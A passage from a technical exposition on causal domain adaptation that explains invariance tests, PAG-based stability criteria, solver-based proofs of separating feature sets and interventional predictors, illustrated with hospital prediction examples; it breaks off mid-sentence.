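Merging environments has a similar effect. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds even if an analyst groups the data wrongly. But if a developer merges two hospitals that treat patients differently, the tests can no longer detect that difference, so a predictor that depends on treatment may pass them.

With a single environment, the empty set always satisfies the hypothesis, so the method almost always returns no features. An analyst can split the records into artificial environments, for instance by the patients' age, as long as the outcome does not affect the variable that defines the split. For prediction, such a split exposes only mechanisms that differ between the age groups. Kostin and colleagues observe that even with several real environments, the method often returns no features or very few of the causes.

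Testing every subset also takes much more computation as features are added, since 40 features have about a trillion subsets. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest using a greedy search or selecting features first, while *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) uses the graph to group equivalent subsets, then searches the groups.

### Two graphs with the same data

None of these tests can help with a shift that has not happened yet. Suppose there is one source environment with one feature X, and the developer expects the mechanism of X to change. Write N(0, v) for a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. Either of two models could have produced the data:

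- Graph A, X → Y: X ~ N(0, 1) and Y = X + N(0, 1).
- Graph B, Y → X: Y ~ N(0, 2) and X = Y/2 + N(0, 1/2).

In graph A, Y has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and its covariance with X is 1. In graph B, X has variance 2/4 + 1/2 = 1, and the covariance is 2/2 = 1. The variances and the covariance are the same in both models, and they determine a joint normal distribution with mean zero, so no amount of data from this environment can distinguish the graphs. In both, the best prediction of Y is the value of X, with a mean squared error of 1, compared with 2 for always predicting zero.

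Now let the mechanism of X change. In graph A, X becomes N(0, 4). In graph B, the effect of Y on X changes sign, so that X = −Y/2 + N(0, 1/2).

| Mean squared error | Before the shift | After the shift in A | After the shift in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Y by X | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Predicting Y by zero | 2 | 5 | 2 |

In graph A, Y is still X plus the same noise, so the first predictor's error does not change, but the variance of Y rises to 4 + 1 = 5. In graph B, the distribution of Y does not change, but Y − X is now 3Y/2 minus the noise, so the first predictor's error becomes (9/4) × 2 + 1/2 = 5. Each predictor is safe in one graph and fails in the other, so neither is certified.

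A developer could hedge by predicting X/3, which has an error of about 2.8 after either shift. But this works only for shifts of about that size. If the variance of X in graph A rose to 100, the error would be about 45.

Data from a second environment, in which X has already shifted, would show which graph is right. Let E be an exogenous context variable that acts on X and records the environment. In graph A, the variance of Y differs between the environments, but Y is independent of E given X. In graph B, Y has the same distribution in both environments, but the slope of Y on X changes from 1 to −1.

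| Y and E | Y and E given X | Edges in the PAG | Stable distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Independent | E ∘→ X → Y | P(Y \| X) |
| Independent | Dependent | E ∘→ X ←∘ Y | P(Y) |
| Dependent | Dependent | An edge between every two variables | Neither |

The first row is graph A and the second is graph B. The third can arise if X causes Y and a latent confounder also affects both. In the first row, the arrowhead at X on the edge between E and X again makes the edge X → Y visible.

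The choice of test matters in this example. The average of Y is zero in both environments under either graph, so a partial correlation between Y and E would detect nothing. The faster of the two tests that Peters and colleagues propose fits one pooled regression and compares its errors across environments. It would detect the change in variance under graph A, but it can wrongly accept X under graph B. If both environments have the same number of cases, the slopes of 1 and −1 cancel, so the regression predicts zero everywhere and its errors have variance 2 in both environments.

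Their slower test fits the regression on all but one environment and checks its predictions in the remaining one. Under graph B, the prediction errors would have variance 5, compared with 1 for the fitted noise, so the test would reject X.

### Invariance specifications

If a developer has records from only one hospital, or expects a new imaging protocol that none of the source hospitals has adopted, they have to declare the shift by naming the mutable variables. Subbaswamy and Saria call a PAG together with a set of mutable variables an invariance specification. It describes all environments that share one causal graph from the PAG's class and differ only in the mechanisms of the mutable variables.

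Stability is defined as if each graph in the class had an extra node for every mutable variable, with an arrow into that variable. A feature set is certified for the specification if it separates the outcome from all these nodes in every graph. Subbaswamy and Saria keep the mutable variables in a separate list and do not draw the extra nodes into the PAG. If nodes added by hand counted as part of the PAG, they would make edges look visible, as E did above, although no data had ruled out a confounder.

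If the data come from several hospitals, the PAG can help us choose the mutable variables. Any variable adjacent to the hospital label may have a mechanism that differs between hospitals, unless the edge has an arrowhead at the label. Subbaswamy and Saria learned a PAG from the records of 24,787 intensive-care patients at three hospitals, with death as the outcome, and found 12 such variables. They declared only two of them mutable, admission type and the time of day of laboratory tests.

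They reasoned that administrative habits should not affect a patient's predicted risk. A shift in a physiological variable such as bicarbonate could reflect a difference in treatment, and a prediction should respond to that. A certificate for this specification does not cover changes in the other ten variables. With data from only one hospital, there is no label to consult, so the list must come from prior knowledge alone.

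### Zhang's criterion

Checking separation in every graph of the class is impractical, but Zhang found conditions for interventions on a variable that a developer can check on the PAG itself. These conditions correspond to separation from an extra parent of that variable, and the specification represents a shift as such a parent.

A path is open given a set if the set does not block it. A variable V is a possible ancestor of a feature if the PAG has a path from V to the feature on which no arrowhead points back towards V. One of three requirements applies to each mutable variable V, depending on how V relates to the feature set **Z**.

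| Mutable variable V | Requirement |
|---|---|
| In **Z** | Every path from V to Y that is open given the rest of **Z** starts with a visible edge out of V |
| Outside **Z**, but a possible ancestor of a feature in **Z** | No path between V and Y is open given **Z** |
| Outside **Z**, and not a possible ancestor of any feature in **Z** | Every path between V and Y that is open given **Z** has an arrowhead at V |

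The extra node's only edge is its arrow into V, so every path from that node to Y passes through V.

If V is one of the features, a path with an arrowhead at V makes V a collider, and conditioning on V connects the extra node to Y. A path that leaves V by a tail makes V a non-collider, so conditioning on V blocks it. If the edge with that tail is invisible, however, the extra node may still be connected to Y, because a latent confounder of V and the next variable could create a second path with an arrowhead at V.

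If V is outside **Z** but may cause one of the features, V may not block either kind of path. Conditioning on an effect of V opens the paths on which V is a collider, and the others stay open at V because V itself is not conditioned on. The feature set is therefore stable in every graph if and only if V and Y are independent given **Z**.

If V does not cause any of the features, it blocks the paths on which it is a collider, so only paths that leave V by a tail matter. Zhang notes that for a single DAG this requirement means that V does not cause Y.

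The rib fracture example shows what the criterion adds to the tests. With an exogenous label, the PAG is E ∘→ X → F → Y, where X is injury and F is fracture, and both directed edges are visible. The source hospitals differ only in how many patients are injured. Suppose the developer wants to use the predictor at a hospital with many elderly patients, where the same injury breaks a rib more often. X and F are then both mutable.

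- The set {F} is certified. The only open path from F to Y is the visible edge F → Y. Injury is outside the set and is an ancestor of F, but conditioning on F blocks the path from injury to Y.
- The set {X} is not certified. Fracture is outside the set and is not an ancestor of injury, so every open path between fracture and Y needs an arrowhead at F. The edge F → Y has a tail there.

Both sets pass every independence test on the source hospitals because the fracture mechanism was the same in all of them. At the new hospital, however, the risk of pneumothorax given injury would change, while the risk given fracture would not. The shift in injury made F → Y visible, and the developer can use this edge to certify a predictor for a shift that none of the sources contained.

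The requirement for possible ancestors is the strictest one for variables outside **Z**, and it involves only an independence. So we can certify **Z** without knowing any edge directions if every mutable variable is outside **Z** and independent of Y given **Z**. For example, with records from one hospital and injury as the only mutable variable, the PAG is X ∘–∘ F ∘–∘ Y, and {F} is certified because injury and pneumothorax are independent given fracture. Directions matter only if a mutable variable is in **Z** or still depends on the outcome given **Z**.

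### Paths of definite status

The circles in a PAG can leave it unclear whether a variable is a collider on a path. Zhang's conditions only apply to paths on which the status of every intermediate variable is known, which Maathuis and Colombo call definite-status paths. There are three ways to know the status of a variable on a path:

- It is a collider if both edges have an arrowhead at it.
- It is a non-collider if at least one edge has a tail at it.
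- It is also a non-collider if both edges have a circle at it and its two neighbours on the path are not adjacent. If it were a collider, it would be unshielded, and the PAG would show the arrowheads.

The rule of d-separation then applies to such a path, with descendants read off the PAG's directed edges.

Paths without definite status can safely be ignored because of a result that Zhang cites from an earlier dissertation. If any graph of the class has an open path between two variables, then the PAG has an open definite-status path between them, although it may run through different variables. A matching result covers the edge marks at V that the criterion requires.

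Zhang gives an example with four variables, here called A, B, C and Y. Every pair is adjacent except A and Y, and every edge end is a circle. A and Y are independent given B and C. If A is mutable, is {B, C} certified?

Every graph of the class implies that A and Y are independent given B and C. The path A – B – C – Y is therefore never open given B and C, although the marks on this path alone do not exclude that both are colliders, which would open it. The paths A – B – Y and A – C – Y have definite status, and conditioning on B and C blocks both, so the criterion certifies {B, C}. Earlier conditions by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines would not have certified this set, because they required that no path be possibly open.

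Zhang proved that the criterion is sound and complete, meaning that its conditions hold if and only if every graph in the class implies stability. If a feature set fails the criterion, at least one graph in the class does not imply stability, so no further analysis of the same PAG can certify the set. Certifying it would require more information, such as another context variable or background knowledge that excludes some of the graphs. Both results assume that the PAG is correct, so an error in an independence test can still lead to a false certificate.

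Listing all the paths in a large PAG is slow. Subbaswamy and Saria, building on a result by Maathuis and Colombo, replace this with one separation test for each mutable variable V. The developer first picks a MAG from the class in which every circle at V has become a tail. The next step depends on V:

- If V is in **Z**, delete the edges out of V that are visible in the PAG, and check whether the rest of **Z** separates V from Y.
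- If V is outside **Z** but a possible ancestor of a feature in **Z**, check whether **Z** separates V from Y in the unchanged MAG.
- Otherwise, delete the edges into V, and check whether **Z** separates V from Y.

Standard software can perform these checks. Subbaswamy and Saria also prove that, under faithfulness, a search with the criterion finds every stable feature set that testing subsets on the sources would find.

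### Stable in all graphs, in some or in none

A feature set that fails the criterion may still be stable in the true graph. Zhang's example, taken from Spirtes and colleagues, has five recorded variables: income, parents' smoking habits, smoking, genotype and lung cancer. In the PAG, smoking and genotype both have directed edges to lung cancer, but only the edge from smoking is visible. The edge between income and smoking has an arrowhead at smoking and a circle at income.

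| Outcome | Features | Mutable variable | Stable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Smoking, genotype | Smoking | All graphs |
| Lung cancer | Smoking, genotype | Income | All graphs |
| Lung cancer | Smoking, genotype | Genotype | Some graphs |
| Smoking | None | Income | Some graphs |
| Lung cancer | None | Smoking | No graph |

Income is independent of lung cancer given smoking and genotype, so a shift in income does not change the distribution of cancer given those two features. A shift in genotype might change it, because a latent confounder could link genotype and cancer, and conditioning on genotype would then open a path between the shift and cancer. The base rate of smoking is stable under a shift in income in the graphs where income and smoking only share a latent cause, but not in those where income affects smoking. The base rate of lung cancer changes with smoking in every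 graph, since smoking causes cancer in all of them.

A developer can discard a feature set that is stable in no graph of the class. A set that is stable in only some of the graphs may be certified once more information is available, and a few labelled cases from the target can also help the developer decide whether to use it.

In the hospital example, records from the first hospital alone give the PAG X ∘–∘ Y ∘–∘ D, where D is the chest drain.

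| Mutable variables | Added information | Certified feature sets |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | None | None |
| Drain | The drain does not cause pneumothorax | The empty set and {injury} |
| Injury and drain | The same, and pneumothorax does not cause injury | None |
| Injury and drain | The same, and there are no latent confounders | {injury} |
| Injury and drain | Records from the second hospital, with an exogenous label | {injury} |

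If only the drain is mutable, it is enough to know from medicine that the edge between pneumothorax and the drain has an arrowhead at the drain. The drain then cannot affect either of the other variables.

If injury is mutable too, the order of events is not enough to show that P(Y | X) is stable. It rules out pneumothorax causing injury, but an unrecorded lung condition could still cause both and make P(Y | X) unstable. Assuming no latent confounders rules out such a condition, and every directed edge then counts as visible. The second hospital's records rule it out with evidence. If the condition existed, the risk of pneumothorax among patients with the same injury status would differ between the hospitals, and in the pooled data it does not.

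## Deciding stability when the outcome is unobserved in the target

We can confirm from the second hospital's records that P(Y | X) is stable only if those records include diagnoses. A hospital that is about to adopt a predictor may have injury records and X-rays for thousands of patients but no confirmed diagnoses. Magliacane and colleagues study this situation, in which the source environments have complete data, the target has data on every variable except the outcome, and the task is to predict the missing outcomes.

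Let C₁ be a context variable that is 0 for source patients and 1 for target patients. The developer wants a feature set that separates C₁ from the outcome Y, but cannot test whether Y is independent of C₁ given those features, because Y is missing for all target patients. As Kostin and colleagues point out, no amount of source data can determine whether this independence holds. The developer has to infer it from other test results and from assumptions.

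In the hospital example, let the first hospital be the source and the second the target. Add another context variable, C₂, for the season, and suppose that icy streets cause more injuries in winter.

| Question | Usable data |
|---|---|
| Does the share of injured patients differ between the hospitals? | Both hospitals |
| Among injured patients, does the share with a visible drain differ between the hospitals? | Both hospitals |
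| Among injured patients, does the risk of pneumothorax differ between the seasons? | First hospital only |
| Among injured patients, does the risk of pneumothorax differ between the hospitals? | None |

### Two assumptions about the target

Magliacane and colleagues' method relies on faithfulness, the Joint Causal Inference assumptions about context variables, and two further assumptions about the target.

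They assume that any conditional independence involving Y that holds in the sources also holds in the target. For example, if the season makes no difference to the risk of pneumothorax among injured patients at the first hospital, it must also make no difference at the second. This assumption would fail if a winter infection that damages the lungs were common only around the second hospital. It is somewhat weaker than requiring the same causal graph everywhere, because the target may have extra independences, such as when an experiment sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes.

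They also assume that C₁ has no direct effect on Y, so the mechanism of the outcome is the same in the target. Without such an assumption, very different risks can fit the same target data. For example, a drain is visible in 33% of injured patients at the first hospital and 5% at the second. The second hospital may take its X-rays earlier, or it may take them at the same stage but far fewer of its patients have pneumothorax.

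| At the second hospital | If X-rays are earlier | If pneumothorax is rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Drain visible, injured patients | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Drain visible, uninjured patients | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Drain visible, patients with pneumothorax | 10% | 80% |
| Drain visible, patients without it | 2% | 2% |
| Pneumothorax among the injured | 40% | 4% |
| Pneumothorax among the uninjured | 10% | 1% |

Injuries and drains have the same distribution in both columns, so no number of undiagnosed patients could show which column is right. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that infinitely many joint distributions of features and outcome fit the same distribution of features. Assuming that C₁ has no direct effect on Y excludes the right-hand column.

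This assumption is plausible in Magliacane and colleagues' example of an experiment that knocks out one gene, since the knockout probably has a direct effect only on that gene's activity. It is harder to defend when the shift is a difference between hospitals. If the second hospital has older patients and nobody records age, the risk given injury may differ, and this counts as a direct effect of C₁ on Y. If age is one of the features, the effect runs through age and the assumption can still hold.

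Sometimes the data support the assumption. Suppose doctors know that pneumothorax causes breathlessness, and the data show that breathlessness is equally common at the two hospitals among patients with the same injury status. If C₁ had a direct effect on Y, it would also affect breathlessness, and under faithfulness the rates of breathlessness among these patients would differ between the hospitals. In general, C₁ has no direct effect on Y if it is independent of some effect of Y, given features that Y does not influence. The drain cannot provide this evidence because its frequency changed.

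A hidden common cause of C₁ and Y, such as living in a polluted neighbourhood, would be as harmful as a direct effect. The randomization assumption excludes such causes. With diagnoses from both hospitals, the developer could have detected the problem from the data, but here they must rely on the assumption.

### Transfer bias and incomplete-information bias

Write m₀(**Z**) for the average outcome given the features **Z** in the sources, m₁(**Z**) for the same average in the target, and **V** for all the available features. The best possible prediction in the target is m₁(**V**). A developer who trains on the sources with the features **Z** obtains m₀(**Z**) instead. Magliacane and colleagues split the difference into two parts:

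m₁(**V**) − m₀(**Z**) = [m₁(**Z**) − m₀(**Z**)] + [m₁(**V**) − m₁(**Z**)].

The first bracket is the transfer bias, which arises because the relation between **Z** and the outcome has changed. The second is the incomplete-information bias, which arises because **Z** leaves out useful features. If **Z** separates C₁ from Y, the transfer bias is zero.

Take an injured patient at the second hospital with no visible drain. Their true risk of pneumothorax, given both facts, is 38%.

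| Features | Predicted risk | Transfer bias (points) | Incomplete-information bias (points) | Total bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 40% | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Drain | 5% | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| Injury and drain | 12% | 26 | 0 | 26 |

For an injured patient with a visible drain, however, the stable predictor is less accurate than the predictor with both features. The true risk is 77%, and the stable predictor gives 40% while the predictor with both features gives 96%. Only 4% of the second hospital's patients have a visible drain, so these cases have little effect on the average error.

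| Mean squared error | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No features (20% for everyone) | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Injury | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Injury and drain | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The predictor with both features is by far the best at the first hospital, but at the second it does worse than predicting the first hospital's base rate for every patient.

Magliacane and colleagues state that, with unlimited data, a predictor based on a separating set has the same mean squared error in the target as in the sources. This is true if the outcome is equally hard to predict at every feature value. In the hospital example, the injury predictor's error rises from 0.14 to 0.19 because outcomes vary more among injured patients and the second hospital has more of them. The developer can calculate the 0.19 in advance by reweighting the first hospital's errors to the second hospital's share of injured patients.

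### Proving that a feature set separates

Magliacane and colleagues give an example in which three test results from the sources are enough to prove that a feature set is separating. Its five variables can stand for the target label C₁, the season C₂, injury (X), pneumothorax (Y) and the drain (D). The developer doesn't know the graph. At the first hospital, tests show that:

- season and pneumothorax are dependent,
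- season and pneumothorax are independent given injury,
- season and drain are independent given pneumothorax.

The proof that {X} separates C₁ from Y has four steps.

1. **Injury causes pneumothorax, and no latent confounder links them.** The season is exogenous, so the first two results form Cooper's three-variable pattern, C₂ → X → Y. They also show that the season affects pneumothorax only through injury. Because independences carry over to the target, the same holds at the second hospital.
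2. **The drain is not a cause of pneumothorax.** If it were, pneumothorax would be a collider on the path C₂ → X → Y ← D, and season and drain would be dependent given pneumothorax. The third result shows that they are independent. The same reasoning rules out a latent confounder of drain and pneumothorax. It also rules out the drain as a cause of injury, because conditioning on pneumothorax, a descendant of injury, would open the path C₂ → X ← D.
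3. **C₁ has no edge to pneumothorax.** The assumptions exclude a direct effect, a hidden common cause and any effect of the patients' condition on the hospital label.
4. **Injury blocks every remaining path that is not already blocked.** C₁ may affect injury directly, and it may be related to the season, but both routes to pneumothorax run through injury. If C₁ affects the drain and the drain is an effect of pneumothorax, there is also a path C₁ → D ← Y. The drain is a collider on it and is not in the feature set, so this path is blocked.

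P(Y | X) is therefore the same at both hospitals. This holds whether the second hospital differs in its injuries, its use of drains, both or neither. Step 2 is needed because, if the drain caused pneumothorax, C₁ could affect the outcome through the drain, and injury would not block that path.

The set {X, D} passes every test at the first hospital. Injury blocks the only path from season to pneumothorax, so the risk given injury and drain is the same in winter and summer. The set also predicts much better there than injury alone. It fails at the second hospital, where an injured patient without a drain has a risk of 38%, not 12%. The source data contain no sign of this problem because season does not affect how the first hospital uses drains or when it takes X-rays.

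This is a counterexample to the assumption in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that a relation invariant across the training tasks is also invariant in the test task. A larger sample from the same sources would only make the developer more confident in {X, D}.

Data on the target's features do help. Given injury, 33% of patients have a visible drain at one hospital and 5% at the other. Conditioning on injury blocks every path from C₁ to the drain through pneumothorax, so the difference must come from a direct effect of C₁ on the drain. A dependence between season and drain at the first hospital would establish that the drain is an effect of pneumothorax, in which case {X, D} is not separating. If the shares had been equal, the same reasoning would have proved that {X, D} is separating, and the developer could have used the more accurate predictor.

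### Searching for a set, or abstaining

Working out such proofs by hand for every case would be impractical, so Magliacane and colleagues use a logic solver, a program that checks which statements follow from a list of rules. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Train a predictor on every subset of features, and rank the subsets by their error in the sources.
2. Run the independence tests. Tests that involve Y use source data only, and the others use the pooled data.
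3. Give the solver the test results and the assumptions as logical rules.
4. Starting with the most accurate subset, check whether the solver can prove that it separates C₁ from Y.
5. Use the first subset with a proof. If there is none, abstain from making a prediction.

For each subset, the solver can prove that it is separating, disprove it, or do neither. A proof means that the subset is separating in every causal graph that fits the rules, the same standard as certification from a PAG. The solver does not have to find the whole graph. A developer can add background knowledge as further rules, for example that drains do not cause injuries.

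Test results from real data can contradict each other, so that no graph fits them all. Magliacane and colleagues therefore weight the results and calculate a confidence that each subset is separating. They accept the first subset with positive confidence. If the tests become reliable as the data grow, the chance of a wrong decision shrinks to zero. With a few hundred patients, though, a positive confidence means only that the evidence favours separation.

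Abstaining makes sense if someone can use another method or collect some diagnoses. A hospital that needs a prediction for every patient would have to use a predictor that has no guarantee and may have a large transfer bias.

### Results on simulated systems and mice

Magliacane and colleagues first simulated 200 random linear systems, each with three measured variables, two context variables and up to two latent confounders. The main test used 1,000 cases for each of three settings, one without an intervention and two with interventions that had large effects. The baseline was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) using the feature subset that predicted best in the sources. Their method ranked subsets the same way but skipped any that it could not show to be separating.

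The method gave an answer for 121 of the 200 systems and abstained on the other 79. On the 121, its predictions had lower errors than the baseline's, and the advantage grew with the size of the interventions. When the interventions were very weak, the method did worse than the baseline because it discarded useful features to avoid a small transfer bias. Accuracy was low with only 100 cases per setting.

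These simulations satisfied the method's main assumptions by design. No target intervention directly affected the outcome, and no intervention affected all the measured variables at once. The results show that the procedure can work when these assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in practice.

The second test used blood measurements from the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, with 441 ordinary mice and about ten mice for each of 13 gene knockouts. Magliacane and colleagues made 1,000 small datasets from these data, each with three measurements and two knockouts. In each dataset, they hid one measurement for the mice with one of the knockouts and tried to predict it. The method abstained on 170 datasets and performed about as well as the baseline on the other 830.

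With so few mice per knockout, the independence tests must have missed many real dependences. A missed dependence can look like an independence and contribute to a false proof, so the lower abstention rate (17%, compared with 40% in the simulations) is not good evidence that the method found more separating sets.

The method could handle only about seven variables on a laptop, because the solver's task grows quickly with the number of variables.

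### Searching only near the outcome

*Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi, 2021) raises this limit by searching only the outcome's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others useless for predicting the outcome. In a DAG, the blanket consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Latent confounders can make it larger.

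Javidian and colleagues' algorithm, SCTL, first finds the outcome's Markov blanket. If the blanket contains no context variable, SCTL returns the whole blanket as the feature set. Otherwise, it tests whether the outcome is independent of the context variables given each subset of the blanket, and returns the subset with the lowest source error among those that pass. They prove that searching inside the blanket is enough, even with latent confounders.

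For n variables and a blanket of size k, the method needs on the order of n + 2ᵏ tests, compared with 2ⁿ for an exhaustive search. With 40 variables and a blanket of eight, that is about 300 tests instead of about a trillion. In the paper's experiments, an exhaustive search on 12 variables ran for 72 hours before crashing without a result.

SCTL's fast approach can return an unstable set when the target has no outcomes. C₁ is constant in the source data, so a blanket algorithm run on those data cannot detect that C₁ belongs to the blanket. In the hospital example, it would find only injury and drain. Since neither is a context variable, SCTL would return {X, D}, the set that fails at the second hospital.

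Javidian and colleagues acknowledge that the true blanket cannot be found in such a case. They suggest using some target cases with known outcomes or a method for learning from incomplete data. With enough diagnoses from the second hospital, C₁ would enter the blanket, and the tests would leave only {X}. Javidian and colleagues also assume that the causal structure around the outcome is the same in the sources and the target, which excludes extra independences near the outcome that Magliacane and colleagues allow.

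The experiments show that the algorithm scales, but they are weaker evidence of stability. In one, the algorithms trained on men and predicted diagnoses for women, using a colorectal cancer dataset with about 400,000 features and 334 samples. From the 100,000 top-ranked features, the better version of SCTL selected 80 and reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a model with all the features. AdaBoost, which ignores causal structure, reached 96.9%. The true graph is unknown, so the result does not show whether the selected features were stable.

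*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) skips the search and assumes that the distribution of the outcome given its Markov blanket is the same in the target. A developer can then train on one source without proving separation. In one simulation, where the shift affected only variables outside the blanket, a predictor restricted to the blanket had a typical error of 1.0, compared with 10.0 for one that used all the variables. But the assumption fails in the hospital example, because the drain is in the blanket and its mechanism changes.

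Javidian also gives a bound that is useful for any stable feature set. A developer has to estimate even a stable relation from limited data, and the estimate may be poor for kinds of patients who are rare in the sources. If no feature value is more than ρ times as common in the target as in the sources, the extra squared error from estimation is at most ρ times as large in the target as in the sources. For injury, ρ is 2, since the share of injured patients doubles. There is no such bound if the target has feature values that never occur in the sources.

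### Inferring how the target differs

A separating set leaves out the drain because its mechanism has changed. If the developer could work out the new mechanism, they could use the drain as well. This is sometimes possible without a single diagnosis. Suppose that P(Y | X) is stable and that injury affects the drain only through pneumothorax. Let a be the share of patients with pneumothorax who have a visible drain at the second hospital, and b the share among patients without it. The drain frequencies among injured and uninjured patients then give two equations:

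0.4a + 0.6b = 0.052
0.1a + 0.9b = 0.028

The solution is a = 0.10 and b = 0.02, the second hospital's true rates. With these rates, the developer can predict a risk of 77% for an injured patient with a drain and 38% for one without, and both kinds of bias disappear. In practice the estimates would be noisy. With 300 injured and 150 uninjured patients, the standard error of the estimate of a would be about five percentage points, half the value of a.

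Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020) develop this idea into a general method in *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*. They use an augmented DAG in which each variable whose conditional distribution changes across environments has an extra parent θ. Each θ has one value per environment, which describes the conditional distribution in that environment. The θ variables are independent of each other.

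The method learns the graph from the sources by adapting CD-NOD. If the distributions of two variables change together whichever way the edge between them points, the method merges the variables into one node. If some edges still have no direction, it picks any one DAG from the equivalence class.

This DAG need not be the causal graph. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a disease causes symptoms, and patients choose a clinic according to how severe their symptoms are. The distribution of symptoms differs between clinics, but the risk of disease given the symptoms does not. The method would draw an arrow from symptoms to disease, which is causally wrong but correctly describes which distribution changes between clinics.

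To predict an outcome y for a target patient with features x, the method averages over the possible values of θ:

P(y | x, target features) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | target features) dθ.

The second factor is the probability of each θ given the features of all the target patients. It depends on a prior that describes how much each θ tends to vary between environments. Only the distributions of the outcome and its direct effects in the DAG matter, so the method can ignore changes elsewhere.

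With the prior, the developer can predict the outcome even if the target's features do not determine θ. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the outcome Y has variance θ_Y, and the feature X equals Y plus noise with variance θ_X. In the target, the developer sees only the variance of X, which is the sum θ_Y + θ_X. The priors on θ_Y and θ_X are gamma distributions with means 3 and 1.5. On average, θ_Y therefore makes up two-thirds of the sum, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the best prediction of Y is two-thirds of X.

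In this example, the two-thirds comes entirely from the prior and would be the same whatever the variance of X in the target. Unlabelled data from the target cannot correct the prior if it is wrong, and a prior based on two or three source environments may well be wrong.

The method also assumes that the target comes from the same population of environments as the sources. If the drain mechanism never changes among the sources, the learned graph has no θ for the drain, so the method would treat the drain as stable and fail at the second hospital. The solver-based method can handle a change that no source contains, although it may have to abstain.

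In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the method had the largest advantage over the alternatives when relations between features and outcome clearly changed. One task was to locate a device in a hallway from the strength of Wi-Fi signals, which varies over time. After training on two periods, the method was right in 71% to 85% of cases in the third, while no alternative exceeded 49%. Another task was to classify blood cells from new patients, using three other patients as sources. There the method reached 96.8%, only slightly above the 95.7% of a neural network trained on the pooled sources. Neither experiment tests the method on a kind of change deliberately left out of the sources.

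Ng and colleagues also allow the outcome's mechanism to change. Their method learns hidden variables behind an input such as an image, and separates those that matter for the outcome into its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. They prove the target distribution is identifiable if the changes involve only a few parameters and there are enough varied source environments. With ten hidden variables, their conditions require more than 20 sources, but the image datasets in their experiments have three.

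## Predictors from interventional distributions that a partial graph identifies

Working out how a mechanism has changed requires data from the target. A developer who has none can sometimes remove the changed mechanism from the prediction instead. In Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria's lung cancer example, hospitals differ in how they prescribe aspirin, and nobody recorded smoking. Aspirin relieves chest pain and is also a sign of smoking, so conditioning on either aspirin or pain makes the prediction depend on the hospital. Pain is still informative, though, and cancer causes it in the same way everywhere.

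Suppose the records also show who has been exposed to asbestos, and that 10% of exposed patients have lung cancer.

| Share of patients with chest pain | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Taking aspirin | 40% | 10% |
| Not taking aspirin | 80% | 30% |

An interventional predictor gives the probability of cancer if someone had set the patient's aspirin use from outside to its actual value. For an exposed patient who takes aspirin and still has pain, this is 0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 31%. It is 23% if the same patient takes no aspirin, because pain despite aspirin is stronger evidence of cancer.

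The predictor uses aspirin to interpret the pain but not as a sign of smoking, because only the link between aspirin and smoking depends on prescription policy. The calculation needs only ordinary records, so no experiment is required.

### Why these distributions are stable

Let **M** be the set of mutable variables and **Z** a set of other features. The predictor is P(Y | **Z**, do(**M**)), where the do operator sets each variable in **M** to the patient's own value. In the graph, this deletes every edge into **M**.

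Subbaswamy and Saria prove that this distribution is stable. The extra node that represents a shift has only one edge, an arrow into a mutable variable, and the intervention deletes that edge. The node is then not connected to Y, whatever **Z** contains, so the distribution is the same in all environments that differ only in the mechanisms of **M**.

The proof does not depend on the direction of any edge between the recorded variables, so it holds in every graph of the class. A conditional distribution P(Y | **Z**) is easy to estimate but may be unstable, whereas an interventional distribution is always stable but the developer may be unable to compute it. In the PAG X ∘–∘ Y with X mutable, for example, P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X) if X causes Y without confounding and P(Y) if Y causes X, and the data do not distinguish these two cases.

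Interventional distributions can retain information that every stable feature set loses. Pain is an effect of both aspirin and cancer, so conditioning on it normally opens a path from the hospital to cancer. Intervening on aspirin cuts the hospital's arrow into aspirin, which removes that path, so the predictor can use pain. The same would work for breathlessness in the pneumothorax example if the chest drain relieves it.

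The outcome Y can't be in **M**, because setting Y from outside would leave nothing to predict. The method therefore doesn't protect against changes in the mechanism of Y.

### The steps of I-SPEC

I-SPEC, Subbaswamy and Saria's framework, searches for the best predictor of this kind. It takes data from one or more source environments and needs none from the target.

1. **Learn the PAG.** Run FCI on the pooled data with an exogenous environment column E, or without E if there is only one environment.
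2. **Declare the mutable variables.** The developer can choose all the variables that E may point to in the PAG, only some of them, or others that prior knowledge suggests. This completes the invariance specification.
3. **Go through every subset of the features.** First check whether the subset is stable as it stands, using Zhang's criterion. If it is, add the ordinary conditional distribution to the list of candidates.
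4. **Otherwise, try the interventional distribution.** Remove the mutable variables from the subset, call the rest **Z**, and run an identification algorithm called CIDP on P(Y | **Z**, do(**M**)). If CIDP returns a formula, add the distribution to the candidates.
5. **Keep the best candidate.** Fit each one on source data and choose the one with the lowest error on held-out validation data.

Validation data from the sources show which stable predictor is most accurate there, but they do not help establish stability. If no candidate passes either test, I-SPEC returns nothing.

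### Computing the distribution from a partial graph

Subbaswamy and Saria illustrate the method with a graph that matches the cancer example. Here X₁ is aspirin use, X₂ is pain, X₃ is asbestos exposure and Y is cancer. The true graph has the edges E → X₁, X₁ ↔ Y, X₃ → Y, X₁ → X₂ and Y → X₂, and only X₁ is mutable.

With correct independence tests, FCI recovers most of it. E and Y are independent but become dependent given X₁, which makes X₁ a collider between them. X₁ and X₃ are independent but become dependent given Y, so Y is a collider too. The edge between X₁ and Y thus has an arrowhead at each end. E and X₂ are independent given X₁ and Y, and so are X₃ and X₂, which gives the two arrows into X₂. The PAG is

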